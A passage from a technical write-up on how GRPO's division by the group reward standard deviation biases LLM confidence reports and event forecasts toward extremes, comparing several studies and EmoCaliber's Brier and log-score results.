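Several other studies also left out the division. Damani and colleagues did so for all their training, following Turtel and colleagues, because they thought it might help with extreme miscalibration. *AlphaBet* did so in its main experiments. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B with and without the division and found that removing it raised the paper's measure of faithful confidence by 0.06 on average.

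Removing the division can also help for reasons unrelated to scoring rules. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) argues that the division magnifies noise when rewards are noisy and close together. In its experiments, removing the division improved results with a noisy reward model but made little difference with a sparse, noise-free reward. The bias in forecasting is a separate problem, since it would remain even if every outcome were recorded perfectly.

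### The drift toward 0% and 100%

Turtel and colleagues saw forecasts drift toward the extremes when they trained a model to predict real events, using the Brier score as the reward. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% when they removed the division by the group's standard deviation. Many of the forecasts under standard GRPO were exactly 0% or 100%. For example, when the question was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model's reasoning put the chance at almost zero, but its forecast was exactly zero.

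The share of extreme forecasts is an imperfect measure of overconfidence because some events are almost certain. But the two versions differed only in the division, and the forecasts of exactly 0% for events that the model considered possible are clear errors.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a different explanation in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*. They warn that training on outcomes can produce extreme forecasts after enough epochs (passes through the training data), and they suggest early stopping. They cite Turtel and colleagues, but Turtel's team showed the model each question only once, because further passes caused severe overfitting. Repeated exposure therefore can't explain the drift that Turtel's team reported.

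Overfitting could still cause extreme forecasts elsewhere. A model that has already been trained on a question's outcome gets the highest reward by reporting 0% or 100% when the question is repeated, and it may become similarly extreme on new questions. But the gene experiment suggests that repetition isn't enough to cause overconfidence. After 15 epochs, the three algorithms without the division were still well calibrated on unseen genes, while standard GRPO was highly overconfident. The paired runs in *AlphaBet* also used the same data, and the excess confidence appeared with normalization.

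For forecasts of shared outcomes, normalization is therefore the best-supported explanation. Both problems get worse with more training, so early stopping may help with either one, and its success wouldn't show which was the cause.

### When each response has its own answer

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes normalized GRPO as the typical way to train answers and confidence together. In that setting, responses to the same question can give different answers, and a large group usually contains both right and wrong ones. The standard deviation of the group's rewards then barely depends on whether any one response is right, so the bias against honest reports mostly disappears.

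The distortion returns when all the responses in a group are right or all are wrong. Their rewards then differ only because their stated confidences differ, and normalizing magnifies those differences. If each response has a 90% chance of being right, all four responses in a group of four are right 66% of the time and all four are wrong only 0.01% of the time. Nearly all the groups with matching results therefore push confidence upward. In a group of 32, all the responses are right only about 3% of the time. In a group of two, the push toward higher confidence is as strong as it is for a shared outcome, since 0.9² − 0.1² and 0.9 − 0.1 both equal 0.8.

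Large groups have a milder problem. The division gives more weight to questions on which rewards vary little, often because the policy nearly always gets them right or nearly always gets them wrong. Suppose the policy can't distinguish two equally common kinds of question, and it gets the first kind right 95% of the time and the second 50% of the time. The honest report for both is 72.5%. Under the Brier score with a bonus of 1, if the reports are all similar, each question's weight is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the policy's success rate on it. The first kind then counts more than twice as much as the second, and the best report rises to about 81%. If the success rates were 5% and 50%, the best report would fall from 27.5% to about 19%.

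*EmoCaliber* (2025) tested normalization in this setting. Its model names the emotion an image conveys and states its confidence. The reward combines a scoring rule with a correctness bonus of 1. Before reinforcement learning, the model's average Brier loss was 0.205.

| Scoring rule in the reward | Brier loss, normalized | Brier loss, not normalized |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.350 | 0.337 |
| Log | 0.341 | 0.200 |

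Removing the division made a large difference with the log score but left the model severely overconfident with the Brier score. *EmoCaliber* attributes this to the Brier score's milder penalties: raising confidence in a wrong answer from 90% to 100% increases the penalty by only 0.19. Mild penalties would explain why overconfidence is slow to correct, but not why training increased it. Damani and colleagues also used the Brier score without the division, and their model became well calibrated. *EmoCaliber* describes its training as notably unstable, with small changes in the set-up leading to very different results, so normalization is probably only one cause of the overconfidence there.
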